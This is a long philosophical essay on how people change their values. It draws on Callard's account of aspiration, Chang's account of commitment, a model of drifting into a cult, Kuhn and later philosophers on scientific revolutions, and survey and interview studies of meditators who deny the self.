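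As Katsafanas (2019) describes her in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, the student has to bribe herself with chocolate to keep listening, and she daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who understands what she hears. A real music lover would need neither. The student also wants a good grade, but she would refuse a shortcut that got her the grade without learning to appreciate music. A classmate who wants only the grade would gladly take it.

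It is hard to say why the student listens. If she says "because music is wonderful", she is pretending to a love she doesn't have yet, but if she says "for the grade", she sounds like her classmate. Callard thinks the two combine into a single *proleptic*, or anticipatory, reason. Part of it appeals to the person she is now, and the rest is the value of music itself, which she will grasp properly only if she succeeds. She knows that the reason she can give today is incomplete, and she expects to understand the rest later.

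Callard uses this to answer a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she hasn't really changed, as when someone takes up exercise because she already cares about her health. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to have come from luck or outside influence, so she didn't change herself. Callard replies that the student's new values don't have to get their authority from her old ones. Her present efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the listener she is trying to become, so the earlier self is "the borrower of normative authority". This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because her present desires cause her to listen and her later understanding only sets the standard for her efforts.

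When a slow movement bores her, she suspects that she has missed something and plays it again, rather than concluding that the movement is boring. She can do this without having the later standpoint, much as a beginner in French can know that her accent is wrong before she can get it right.

On this view, the later standpoint has authority only if the student has gained the understanding she was after, and being glad of the change does not show that she has. Suppose a drug made her adore every symphony without hearing any more in it than before. She would be glad she took it, but she would still lack that understanding. Her aim also differs from the aim of discovery that Paul describes, which she would achieve even if she discovered that symphonies are dull.

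Katsafanas doubts that a change of values still under way needs a special kind of reason. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. As running got easier, he noticed new pleasures in it, such as a sense of control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed as he did. He also points out that people often act sensibly without being able to say much about their goals.

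Wolfson (2024) argues in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard makes the student too ignorant. A person who sets out to love music has normally enjoyed some of it already, and that enjoyment draws her on. Both points are plausible, and they make the student easier to defend because she doesn't have to take her future self entirely on trust. The first time she notices a theme returning and enjoys it, she has a little evidence that there is more to hear.

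### Creating a reason by committing

The student relies on a value that she only partly grasps. Chang thinks that people can sometimes supply the missing reason themselves.

Suppose that having a child would be better for a woman in some ways and worse in others, and that neither life is better overall. Chang tests whether the two lives are equally good by adding a small improvement to one, such as a part-time nanny to parenthood. If both lives were worth exactly 10, parenthood with a nanny would be worth slightly more than 10, so it would be better. If it still isn't clearly better, the original two lives were not equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A table with one number for each option can't represent this, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

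When the woman's other reasons run out in this way, Chang thinks she can create a new one by committing herself to something about one of the options, such as the bond between parent and child. She then has most reason to have a child, and the commitment has changed who she is before any child exists. She could instead *plump* for an option arbitrarily. Or she could drift, which for Chang includes having a child because all her friends are having children, or because she is terrified that on her deathbed she will regret not having one.

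One objection is that people could justify anything by committing to it. In an example Chang takes from the philosopher Jerry Cohen, a Mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang answers that commitments count only after the other reasons have run out. If having a child would make the woman suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice.

It is harder to explain how an act of will could create a reason at all, and Chang admits in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. A sceptic could say that the woman merely settled an open question and stuck to her answer. It is also unclear which of her judgments would show that the reasons have run out, since she may think childlessness is clearly better before having a child and think the reverse afterwards. Chang can say that both rankings are reasonable because the two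 lives are on a par. But the woman can't easily distinguish that from a case in which one life is better and she doesn't know which.

### Small steps into a cult

A gradual change can also go badly wrong. A lonely woman might accept a group's invitation to a free dinner, then attend weekly meetings, go on a retreat and lend the group money. Twelve steps later, she might be living in its house and no longer speaking to her sister.

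Here is a simple model with invented numbers. At each stage she most likes the idea of being one step further in, until she reaches the twelfth and is happy to stay. The value she gives to any stage is minus its distance from the one she likes best:

| Her values | Staying outside | After step 1 | After step 6 | After step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 0 | −5 | −11 |
| After step 6 | −7 | −6 | −1 | −5 |
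| After step 12 | −12 | −11 | −6 | 0 |

Every step looks like an improvement when she takes it. At the start, though, she would have rated the life she ends up with at −11 and never getting involved at −1. If she had known that the dinner would lead to that life, she would have stayed at home. But she was drifting, and her hosts didn't tell her about the later steps.

Reversible steps protect her well against surprises, such as finding the meetings tedious, but not against a change in the values she would use to decide whether to leave. After six steps she can still go back to her old life, but going back is now worth −7 to her and staying is worth −1.

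The recruit is also uncomfortably similar to the runner and the music student. She has reasons that make sense to her at every stage, and they multiply as she goes on, just as Katsafanas's did. Callard says that aspirants do work they don't always enjoy, pretend even to themselves that they enjoy it, and resist the temptation to give up. A cult could encourage its members to do the same. When the recruit has doubts, she may take them as a sign that she hasn't got far enough, as the student does with her boredom.

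According to Rosen (2019), in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, Callard holds that nobody can aspire to something that isn't good, so someone working to become a gangster isn't an aspirant. "Aspire" is then rather like "learn", since nobody can learn that Paris is in Spain, but a person can be convinced that he has. The would-be gangster can be equally convinced that she is aspiring, and Callard says that an aspirant can't be sure she wants the new value until she has finished. Wolfson notes that Callard recognises the danger that an aspirant will find nothing at the end, and suggests that Callard's own theory may be an example.

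Callard's remarks about teachers suggest a better reply. She compares an aspirant to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces the helper's support with her own balance. A good music teacher's student can eventually disagree with the teacher about a performance. If the recruit needs her leader's approval for more and more of her decisions, the leader's help is making her more dependent when it should make her less so. Her sister could notice this halfway through the change, without first deciding whether the group's teachings are true. The check isn't foolproof, since a thoroughly convinced member may need no support and may recruit others.

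One might also ask whether the person who began would have been horrified by the result. But that test condemns too much. Take a slaveholder's son who reads a pamphlet, argues with its author, makes new friends and by forty is an abolitionist. At eighteen he would have been horrified too. His earlier horror was a reason to look carefully at how he changed, and it didn't show that he had gone wrong. It matters more whether the people who influenced him hid where they were taking him, cut him off from anyone who disagreed or punished him for doubting. (Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre proposed tests of whether such a transition is a gain, which philosophers have also discussed in connection with changes of scientific theory.)

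The woman could have protected herself by giving her sister a letter before the first dinner that listed what would count as going too far. Parfit's Russian asked something similar of his wife. But an absolutely binding letter would also have stopped the young abolitionist, so the woman would do better to ask her sister to make her stop and listen than to forbid anything.

Chang's limit on commitments gives the right result here, because commitments cannot outweigh good reasons to leave, whether the recruit has made one or twelve. Unfortunately, the recruit no longer sees those reasons as good.

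### Changes that nobody worked towards

Nobody aspires to be attacked or to lose a spouse. A religious experience may come without warning, and *The Problem of Transformative Experience*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, also lists it among unchosen changes.

Callard accepts that an accident is sometimes enough to change a person's values, but adds that a sudden experience is often only the beginning. Someone overwhelmed at a concert still has years of listening ahead of her, and will probably say later that she hardly knew that evening what was valuable about the music. Aspiration can also follow an event that nobody wanted. Some couples who had built their whole future around children, and then find that they can't have any, work their way to embracing a life without them. Others try and fail. When a couple succeeds, an observer may wonder whether they have discovered something good or are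 consoling themselves like Aesop's fox, and their hard work doesn't settle the question.

Sudden conversion is the most difficult case for this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Saul, who in the New Testament sets out for Damascus and becomes the apostle Paul after a vision on the road. He wasn't trying to become a Christian, and in the usual telling he was persecuting Christians. He may have spent years afterwards learning what his new faith involved, but the vision gave him the standard he used to judge his progress. He can't use aspiration to decide whether to trust the vision. He can't use Chang's proposal either, because before the vision he didn't consider the reasons to be on a par.

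Becoming a parent can be a change someone works toward, as in the music class, or one that comes without preparation, as on the road to Damascus. Suppose one woman has spent years with her friends' children, partly understands what parents value about raising them, and wants to understand more. She can have a child for a reason she knows is incomplete and try to understand it better as she goes. Another woman has no such understanding and isn't drawn to parenthood. Callard's account explains how someone already drawn to a new value can rationally keep pursuing it, but it gives the second woman no reason to start.

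## Evidence from the history of science: standards that change along with theories

Some philosophers think that scientists who adopt a radically new theory are in a position like Saul's, because their standards change along with the theory. Such a change is easier to judge in science than in private life, because both sides left written records that later generations can use to check what was lost.

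The idea comes mainly from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. He thought scientists in a mature field normally work from a *paradigm*, an accepted achievement from which they learn a theory, methods and standards together. A revolution replaces one paradigm with another and can change which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

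The two sides' arguments are then partly circular, because each theory more or less meets its own supporters' standards and falls short of some of its opponents'. Since no theory solves every problem, the two sides also have to ask which problems are most important to have solved, and Kuhn calls this a question of values. He compares changing sides to a conversion and says that proof cannot force it.

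### Different standards and different meanings

Kuhn calls such paradigms *incommensurable*. In one sense, this means they share no standard by which anyone could compare them without favouring one.

Kuhn also uses the word for changes of meaning. Mass always stays the same in Newton's physics, but in Einstein's it can turn into energy, so the two theories don't use "mass" in quite the same sense. Similarly, the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves took "earth" to mean, in part, something that stays still. (The ontological crises of machines are a related problem.)

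People can understand each other's words and still disagree about standards. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish community and that of the English plantation owners. She can speak to either side in its own terms, but that doesn't settle which side she should take. Changes in personal values are often like this. A childless woman and a mother mean much the same thing by "friends" and "sleep" but disagree about how much these matter.

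### Why metals are alike

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston, which they give off as they burn. They also thought that every metal was an "earth" combined with phlogiston. This shared ingredient explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do.

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that a burning substance combines with oxygen. His theory explained how much substances weigh before and after a reaction, but it could not explain why metals are alike. Phlogiston chemists had hardly tried to explain the weights.

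By the older chemists' standard, this was a serious loss, because explaining the qualities of substances was one of chemistry's recognised tasks. Lavoisier's opponents complained that he was giving up real explanations for a mere name. But for much of the nineteenth century, his successors didn't count it against a theory that it failed to explain the qualities of compounds.

In the twentieth century, quantum mechanics led chemists back to the question of why substances have the qualities they do. Chemists can now explain colour and other qualities, and they attribute the shared properties of metals to electrons that move freely through them. They have therefore regained the kind of explanation they had lost, but without phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Kuhn says that chemistry lost a solution as well as a question when it adopted Lavoisier's theory. By today's standards the solution was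 false, so the lasting loss was that chemists neglected a good question for over a century.

The older chemists were right that the question mattered, but their answer was wrong. When their successors dropped that answer, they mistakenly thought nothing was missing. A parent who sincerely reports no loss could be in the same position as a chemist in 1850, who didn't miss an explanation that nobody around him was looking for.

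### Gravity without contact

Seventeenth-century physicists had recently rid their subject of explanations they considered empty. Aristotle's followers had said that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. The playwright Molière mocked such explanations with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The new physicists wanted to explain everything by the size, shape and motion of tiny particles, which could affect each other only by touching.

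Isaac Newton's theory of gravity broke this rule. It described how strongly bodies attract each other but not what pushes or pulls them. By the standard of the time, an attraction across empty space was no better an explanation than Molière's sleep-inducing power. Newton and many later physicists looked for a mechanism without success, and others rejected the theory for lacking one. But physicists needed the theory, and by the middle of the eighteenth century nearly all of them accepted gravity as a basic property of matter.

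A physicist who still required forces to be explained by contact between bodies would have said that physics had given up explaining why things fall. His younger colleagues thought they had dropped a pointless requirement. Dropping it let researchers study electrical attraction at a distance in its own right, for example, which led to Benjamin Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge.

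Physicists had abandoned the question of what causes gravitational attraction, but it turned out to be a good one, because Einstein later explained the attraction by the curvature of space and time. His explanation would have only partly satisfied seventeenth-century physicists, because it doesn't involve particles bumping into each other.

Kuhn concludes that standards changed in the eighteenth century without rising or falling, and that nobody had an outside standard for calling the change better or worse. This is a little too strong. Physicists on both sides wanted to predict the movements of the planets, and Newton's theory was much better at this than its rivals. They lacked only a common standard for deciding whether that success made up for the theory's failure to provide a mechanism for gravity.

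### Five values that scientists share

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice of theories to "mob psychology". He answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), where he lists five things that scientists on both sides of a revolution want from a theory:

- accuracy, or agreement with experiments and observations
- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories
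- scope beyond the facts it was designed to explain
- simplicity
- fruitfulness in leading to new discoveries

Scientists can share all five values and still reasonably disagree, because the values are imprecise and can conflict. Consistency favoured the old view that the earth stands still, since the physics of the day relied on it to explain falling stones and water pumps. Which system was simpler depended on how simplicity was judged. Calculating a planet's position took as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two.

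Here is Kuhn's chemical example with invented numbers. Suppose that, out of 10, the oxygen theory scores 9 for explaining weights and 2 for explaining why metals are alike, and that the phlogiston theory scores 3 and 8. One chemist gives a weight of 0.7 to the first task and 0.3 to the second:

Oxygen: (0.7 × 9) + (0.3 × 2) = 6.9

Phlogiston: (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 8) = 4.5

Another chemist reverses the weights:

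Oxygen: (0.3 × 9) + (0.7 × 2) = 4.1

Phlogiston: (0.3 × 3) + (0.7 × 8) = 6.5

Both chemists value accuracy, agree on how well each theory does each task, and make no arithmetic mistakes. They are like two friends of Aneri who agree on how much she would value each job but give different weights to her present self.

The example assumes that the scores share a scale. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument, which uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If each value provides only a ranking of three or more theories from best to worst, no rule that meets certain reasonable conditions can always combine the rankings into one. Using scores avoids this result, but then someone has to say how much simplicity is worth a given amount of accuracy.

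Kuhn's reply answers the charge of irrationality, since scientists who choose differently can all have good reasons. But the comparison with personal values is limited. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton objects that the word "values" wrongly suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. An astronomer who stops caring about accuracy will keep being wrong about where the planets are, but nothing comparable happens to a man who cares more about his friends than his family.

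### Changing one thing at a time

Kuhn thought that scientists couldn't move between paradigms step by step. The philosopher Larry Laudan disagreed, though he accepted much of Kuhn's account of the history of science. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan says that new theories often fail to explain everything the old ones explained, and that scientific methods change too. But in his 1984 book *Science and Values*, he argues that theories, methods and aims usually change one at a time, so scientists can judge a change in one by the other two. For example, they can criticise an aim by showing that no known method could achieve it.

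Newton's case fits Laudan's view better than Kuhn's. Many physicists accepted Newton's theory while still demanding that gravity be explained by contact between bodies, and some spent years trying to provide such an explanation. They dropped the demand only after a long search had failed, which even someone who believed in the demand could recognize as a reason to give it up.

Small steps didn't protect the cult recruit. But throughout their dispute, physicists could check Newton's theory against the positions of the planets, which didn't depend on anyone's idea of a good explanation. The recruit would have been safer with a similar check, such as whether she was still sleeping well and had any savings left.

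### How the old and new views see each other

A person who accepts a new theory can usually make sense of the old one, but the reverse is often not true. Van Fraassen (2002) explains in his *Précis* of *The Empirical Stance* that scientists who look back on a revolution can understand the earlier view and approve of the change. The new view looked absurd to those who still held the old one, and nothing they believed could justify adopting it. Kuhn gives the example of people who scoffed at Einstein because they had always used "space" to mean something flat, which couldn't be curved. Physicists who accept Einstein's theory, by contrast, can show why Newton's equations work so well for anything moving much more slowly than light.

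Van Fraassen points out that a scientific revolution doesn't fit the usual pattern of decision theory. A decision-theoretic calculation would have to use the probabilities and values that scientists held before the change, and those are what the dispute is about. He therefore thinks that something like emotion has to move scientists to the new theory. On his view, a change can be rational if reason permits it without requiring it.

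*Being Moved by a Way the World is Not* says he aims to show that a revolution was a good move from both the earlier and the later standpoint. That is hard to show if the earlier scientists found the new view absurd, but more plausible if they already knew that their own theory was in trouble.

The asymmetry alone is weak evidence for the later standpoint, because converts of all kinds can explain their old views. Kuhn notes that a convert to Copernicus's astronomy, looking at the moon, says that he once took it for a planet and was mistaken, not that he used to see a planet and now sees a satellite. New parents and new cult members may likewise say "I simply didn't understand."

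Van Fraassen also requires supporters of a new theory to explain how the old one succeeded so well even though it was false. Such an explanation is harder to fake. For example, cult leaders who tell a recruit that her old life was worthless will struggle to explain why she enjoyed it.

### A test of the change itself

MacIntyre and the philosopher Charles Taylor developed this idea into a test. MacIntyre's essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977, begins with crises in ordinary lives, such as that of a man who believes his employers value him highly until they fire him. MacIntyre argues that someone in such a crisis needs a new story that explains how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly. He then applies the same idea to science.

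In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor describes the test as a way to judge a move from one view to another without first finding a standard outside both. The move is a gain if supporters of the new view can convincingly explain it as an advance, and supporters of the old view could not explain the reverse move as an advance equally convincingly. He distinguishes three ways of showing that a move is a gain.

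The new view may solve a problem that supporters of the old one already recognised. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it. They knew that this made it hard to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and they looked in vain for whatever was pushing it. According to later theories of inertia, steady motion doesn't need a cause, which solves the problem and explains why the search failed.

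Sometimes the new view succeeds in a way that supporters of the old one can't explain. Taylor says that natural philosophers before Galileo wanted to find humanity's proper place in a meaningful order and had no particular interest in controlling nature. Their theory implied that practical knowledge would never amount to much, so the enormous practical success of the new science was a problem for them, even though they could have dismissed it as a lower kind of knowledge. Everyone already accepts that being able to get things done is a sign of some kind of understanding.

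In the remaining type of case, the change is the removal of an error. Taylor's character Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. When he sees that people can, his doubt disappears. He trusts his new view of his feelings because he knows which confusion he removed.

All these arguments are comparative. They show at most that one view is better than another, so a third may be better still.

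### Using the test on personal values

Some moral changes pass the test. Taylor's character Pete screams at his parents and bullies the younger children because he feels cheated. He later realises he had been assuming that the eldest child deserves more. He would never have agreed with this if someone had stated it plainly, and he gives it up once he recognises it. He judges his old behaviour by a standard he already had.

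Taylor thinks some changes in a whole society's values are similar. An eighteenth-century crowd could watch an execution by torture and still think pain mattered. According to Taylor, people believed that a terrible crime had upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment would restore it. If they had good reason to give up that belief, they also had good reason to let their existing dislike of suffering count for more.

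Graham's new view of family life passes because he can explain why he misjudged it before. His new view of ambition would pass only if his old ambition had caused him trouble he recognised at the time.

The test can't settle the case of Pettigrew's adopter. He is doing well by his present ranking of friends and family, and as a father he might do equally well by the opposite one. Neither life would then contain a failure that the other life's values could explain. Without a problem that he would recognise both before and after becoming a father, he can't show at either point that changing to the other ranking is a gain.

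The fact that people don't reverse a change is better evidence in its favor if they could reverse it. Physicists could return to Aristotle's physics, so the fact that they don't is some evidence that the change was an improvement. We learn very little from the fact that no parents become childless again, because they can't.

People move in both directions between religious belief and unbelief. A convert may say that his faith explains his earlier restlessness, while a former believer may say that he used to have faith because he was afraid. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) argues that conversion can be a reasonable step when another tradition resolves a crisis in one's own. This argument doesn't apply to Saul if he had no such crisis before his vision.

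The test can also be abused. A cult leader could tell the recruit that her love for her sister is really fear, and that she will see this once her confusion clears. Pete's case suggests a safeguard: the recruit could ask whether she would have rejected the supposed error if someone had put it to her plainly before she joined. She would have had no reason to stop loving her sister, even if she had agreed that she sometimes feared her.

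Even a change that passes the test can have drawbacks. Taylor thinks that people gain a truer understanding when they learn that their culture is one among many, but that they may be unhappier afterwards and may lose something valuable that they could have only while they took their way of life for granted.

### Do scientists change their minds or die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents"; it triumphs because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Kuhn quotes him, but thinks that most scientists can be persuaded in one way or another. Scientists' eventual agreement is stronger evidence for the new view if its opponents were persuaded, because then some people have held both views and preferred the new one. If the opponents died unconvinced, the scientists who agree today may never have taken the old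 view seriously.

In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested Planck's claim against the reception of Darwin's theory. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in whether the scientists accepted evolution. Ten years is also too short for a whole generation to be replaced, so much of the change must have come from persuasion.

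Azoulay and colleagues (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research fields after 452 leading life scientists died while still active. Relative to similar fields, publications by the dead scientists' collaborators fell, and publications by people who had never worked with those scientists rose by about 8%. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

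These findings are compatible. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, not beliefs, and a field can change direction without anybody in it changing their mind. Their results suggest that a leading scientist's presence can discourage outsiders from entering a field, but don't show that the scientist had rejected good arguments. An increase of 8% is also small enough that persuasion could still play a large part.

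Other evidence is mixed too. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* cites a study in which older scientists were more eager than younger ones to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates. A likely reason is that their jobs were safer, so they risked less by supporting an unorthodox idea.

The naturalists who came to accept Darwin are in one respect better witnesses than contented parents, because they could still read the case against him, discuss it with colleagues who hadn't changed their minds, and change back if it convinced them. A person whose values have changed has no close equivalent, though friends who knew her before and haven't changed with her can partly check her judgment.

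## Evidence from meditators who report that there is no self

Some meditators say they have discovered that they have no self and never had one, which seems to leave nobody to judge the change. For *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview*, Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 meditators about intense experiences, many of them of this kind. One man, whom they call Diego, was meditating and asking himself who he was. His body seemed to vanish into an empty void, and he thought he was "about to be snuffed out". Nothing had ever terrified him more. Later he lost his sense of self again but felt at peace, and he now says he could not have a better insight.

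Before the change, losing the self looks like the greatest possible loss. A new father may lose some ambitions and friendships, but he expects to be there to enjoy what replaces them. After the change, the meditator may say that nothing is missing, because the self he was afraid of losing never existed. This goes further than the view of contented parents, who think childless life was worth less than they had supposed.

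### Believing it, experiencing it and living by it

*No-self* is the Buddhist claim that no lasting, unified self exists behind experience. It doesn't usually mean that there are no people. *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here* (Lindahl and Britton, 2019) quotes a common scholarly view that the Buddha denied only a self that endures as a substance. In the early scriptures, he divides a person into five groups of processes: the body, feelings, perceptions, mental formations such as intentions, and consciousness. The meditator examines each in turn and concludes, "This is not mine, this I am not, this is not my self." Scholars disagree about whether this teaching is a theory of what exists or mainly an instruction for looking at experience.

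Someone can accept that there is no self because of an argument. Parfit reached a similar view by philosophy alone, as David Hume had in the eighteenth century.

Someone can also have an experience in which the self seems absent. A woman Lindahl and Britton interviewed was doing walking meditation when she suddenly knew that nobody was walking. A moment later she felt proud of having noticed, and her sense of self came straight back.

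Someone can also live differently as a result, for example by fearing death less. None of these guarantees the others. A philosopher may accept the argument and still dread dying, and the walker had the experience but mentions no lasting change. People with *depersonalization*, a condition in which their thoughts, feelings or body seem unreal or not their own, may have a similar experience without believing any doctrine about it.

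### Less fear of death and less selfishness

Buddhist philosophers argue that people fear death because they imagine it will destroy a lasting self. If there is no such self, the fear rests on a mistake. Parfit says that his own view of the self eased his fear of death. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that his life used to seem like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared and he felt he was living in the open air. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit (1995) writes that his death "seems to disappear" when he redescribes it as the fact that no later experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones.

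The Indian Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva argued that no-self should also make people less selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably lived between the late seventh and the mid-eighth century. In his poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. What we call "myself" is only a series of events, as an army is only a lot of soldiers.
2. So nobody owns suffering.
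3. So the fact that a pain is "mine" is no reason to remove it before anyone else's.
4. Suffering should be removed because it is suffering, so all of it matters equally.

The comparison with an army comes from Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101*, where he also compares the self to a line of ants.

Suppose a man's concern for his own toothache is 10 and his concern for a stranger's is 1. If the argument works up to step 3, he should care equally about both. But he could do this by caring 10 about both, 1 about both or not at all about either. So losing his special concern for himself need not make him care more about the stranger.

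Śāntideva saw the difficulty. An objector in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103* asks why anyone should avoid sorrow, and Śāntideva answers that all beings want to avoid it. But a being could want to avoid its own sorrow without caring about anyone else's. An objector in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.75* asks for whom we could feel compassion if there are no living beings. Śāntideva replies that we feel it for beings imagined through a delusion, which we keep up for the sake of the goal. This explains how compassion is possible but hardly proves that anyone must feel it.

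Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, replies to the scholar Paul Williams, who thinks Śāntideva's argument has absurd consequences that undermine the altruism it is meant to support. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, examines three scholars' reconstructions of the argument and finds none convincing. The philosopher Susan Wolf objects to Parfit that nothing about how we should live follows from his view of persons. Harris (2018) thinks she is probably right about Parfit but that Buddhists can answer her by appealing to their further claims about impermanence and suffering.

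Śāntideva may not have written the verses on ownerless suffering, or may not have meant them as a proof. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the verses seem to be later additions to a text that Buddhists recited in rituals. If the verses are an exercise for weakening selfishness, we should judge them by whether people who practise it become less selfish.

### Monastics who deny the self and fear its end

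In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues expected people who reject a lasting self to fear death less and be more generous. They surveyed Tibetan monks and nuns at monasteries in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and non-religious Americans.

The researchers asked 520 people how similar they expected their personality, values and goals to be in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The same people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they had a core self that stays the same. An overlapping group of 519 ticked sources of reassurance about death, including the thought that no self stays the same over time anyway. Nearly 1,600 people also filled in a questionnaire about dying in a year's time. Four of its items measured how much the destruction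 of the self frightened them, with higher scores meaning more fear.

| Group | Expected similarity (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Reassured by no-self | Fear of the self's end (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 |
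| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, and every one of them gave a rating of 0 for how similar they would be to their present self in five years. Yet they feared the end of the self far more than any other group. Thirty Tibetan scholars who answered as they thought a good Buddhist should gave this fear an average rating of only 2.23.

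Overall, the monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups on the full fear-of-death questionnaire. Its 31 items also covered topics such as the effects of one's death on one's family and punishment after death.

To test generosity, the researchers asked 1,181 Americans, Hindus and monastics to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of a medicine that would give them six more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants chose ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Of the monastics, 72.1% kept the medicine every time, compared with 34.3% of Hindus, 31.2% of non-religious Americans and 25.7% of American Christians.

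The monastics may have been more honest than the other participants about what they would do, though Nichols and colleagues see no good reason to think so. The monastics may also have thought that a monk or nun would do more good with the extra months. The researchers didn't give this task to lay Tibetans, so we can't tell whether the monastics' answers come from their training or from something else about Tibetans in India. The survey also took place at a single time, so it can't show that learning the doctrine made anyone more afraid.

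It does show that believing in no-self isn't enough to bring the promised calm. Nichols and colleagues suggest that memory keeps the ordinary sense of self alive. However much you have changed since your first kiss, it still seems to you that you were the one who had it. They mention the Tibetan saint Milarepa, whose autobiography describes his overwhelming grief when he found his mother's bones. Monastics may keep this sense of being one person throughout a lifetime but lose the belief that the same self goes on into another life. Death would then end the only self they still feel they have. (They believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, so on this explanation they expect a next life but don't feel that it will be theirs.)

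Defenders of the Buddhist view can reply that none of the participants were long-term meditators. Buddhists traditionally distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which reflection can remove, from an innate one that only prolonged meditation can dislodge. They drew this distinction long before the survey, so they didn't invent it to explain away the results. The reply is a good one, but it leaves a problem for anyone who relies on what people say about their own transformation. Almost all the monastics said that no-self was a reason not to fear death, and as a group they were very afraid of the thing it was supposed to make harmless. (Two-thirds of the Hindus ticked the same item despite believing in a core self, so ticking it may not mean much.)

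### When the self disappears

Lindahl and Britton interviewed people who had meditated seriously. The interviews were part of a project that *The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) describes as a study of effects that meditators rarely report. The researchers recruited Western Buddhists who had found some of their experiences unexpected, difficult or harmful. The interviewers didn't ask directly about the self, but 49 of the 68 interviewees brought up changes to it. Twenty-seven of those 49 were meditation teachers.

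Similar changes could be welcome or dreadful. During a retreat, one woman saw her thoughts as events that arose without belonging to any fixed self, and felt an "immense freedom". A man whose emotions no longer felt like his own wondered whether he had depersonalization. Another woman felt for a year that she was stuck eight to ten inches to the right of her body. She kissed her two young children goodnight but felt nothing for them. A fourth meditator went on a retreat where the only topic was no-self. On her way home, she became too terrified to take another step, and she had agoraphobia for the next nine years.

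Of the 49 people who reported changes in the self, 27 found them distressing and 22 had trouble functioning because of them. Thirty-four people reported the most common change, a weakening of the boundary between oneself and the world, and 35% of them found it distressing. Distress was more common among the 14 people who lost the basic feeling of existing or being present, at 64%. People who had more kinds of change also tended to have more trouble functioning, though the correlation was modest (0.35). Neither a person's Buddhist tradition nor a history of psychiatric illness or trauma predicted who would suffer.

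We can't use these percentages to estimate a new meditator's chances because, as *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* points out, a study that accepts only people with difficulties gives no information about how common difficulties are. The study does show that losing the sense of self is sometimes disastrous, even for experienced Buddhists.

Interviewees also changed their minds about what had happened to them. Some first thought they were ill and later decided they had made progress, especially once the changes were stable and under their control. Others first thought they had made progress and later decided they were ill. So a meditator can have several later standpoints that disagree, and she can't decide which one to trust just by deferring to "the later self".

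Meditation teachers have their own ways of telling progress from illness. *Progress or Pathology?* reports that some Theravāda teachers expect terror at a certain stage, and worry about a student who has to run out of the room but not about one who stays sitting. This rule is sensible for deciding who needs help, but a student who stays sitting could still be wrong about what she has seen.

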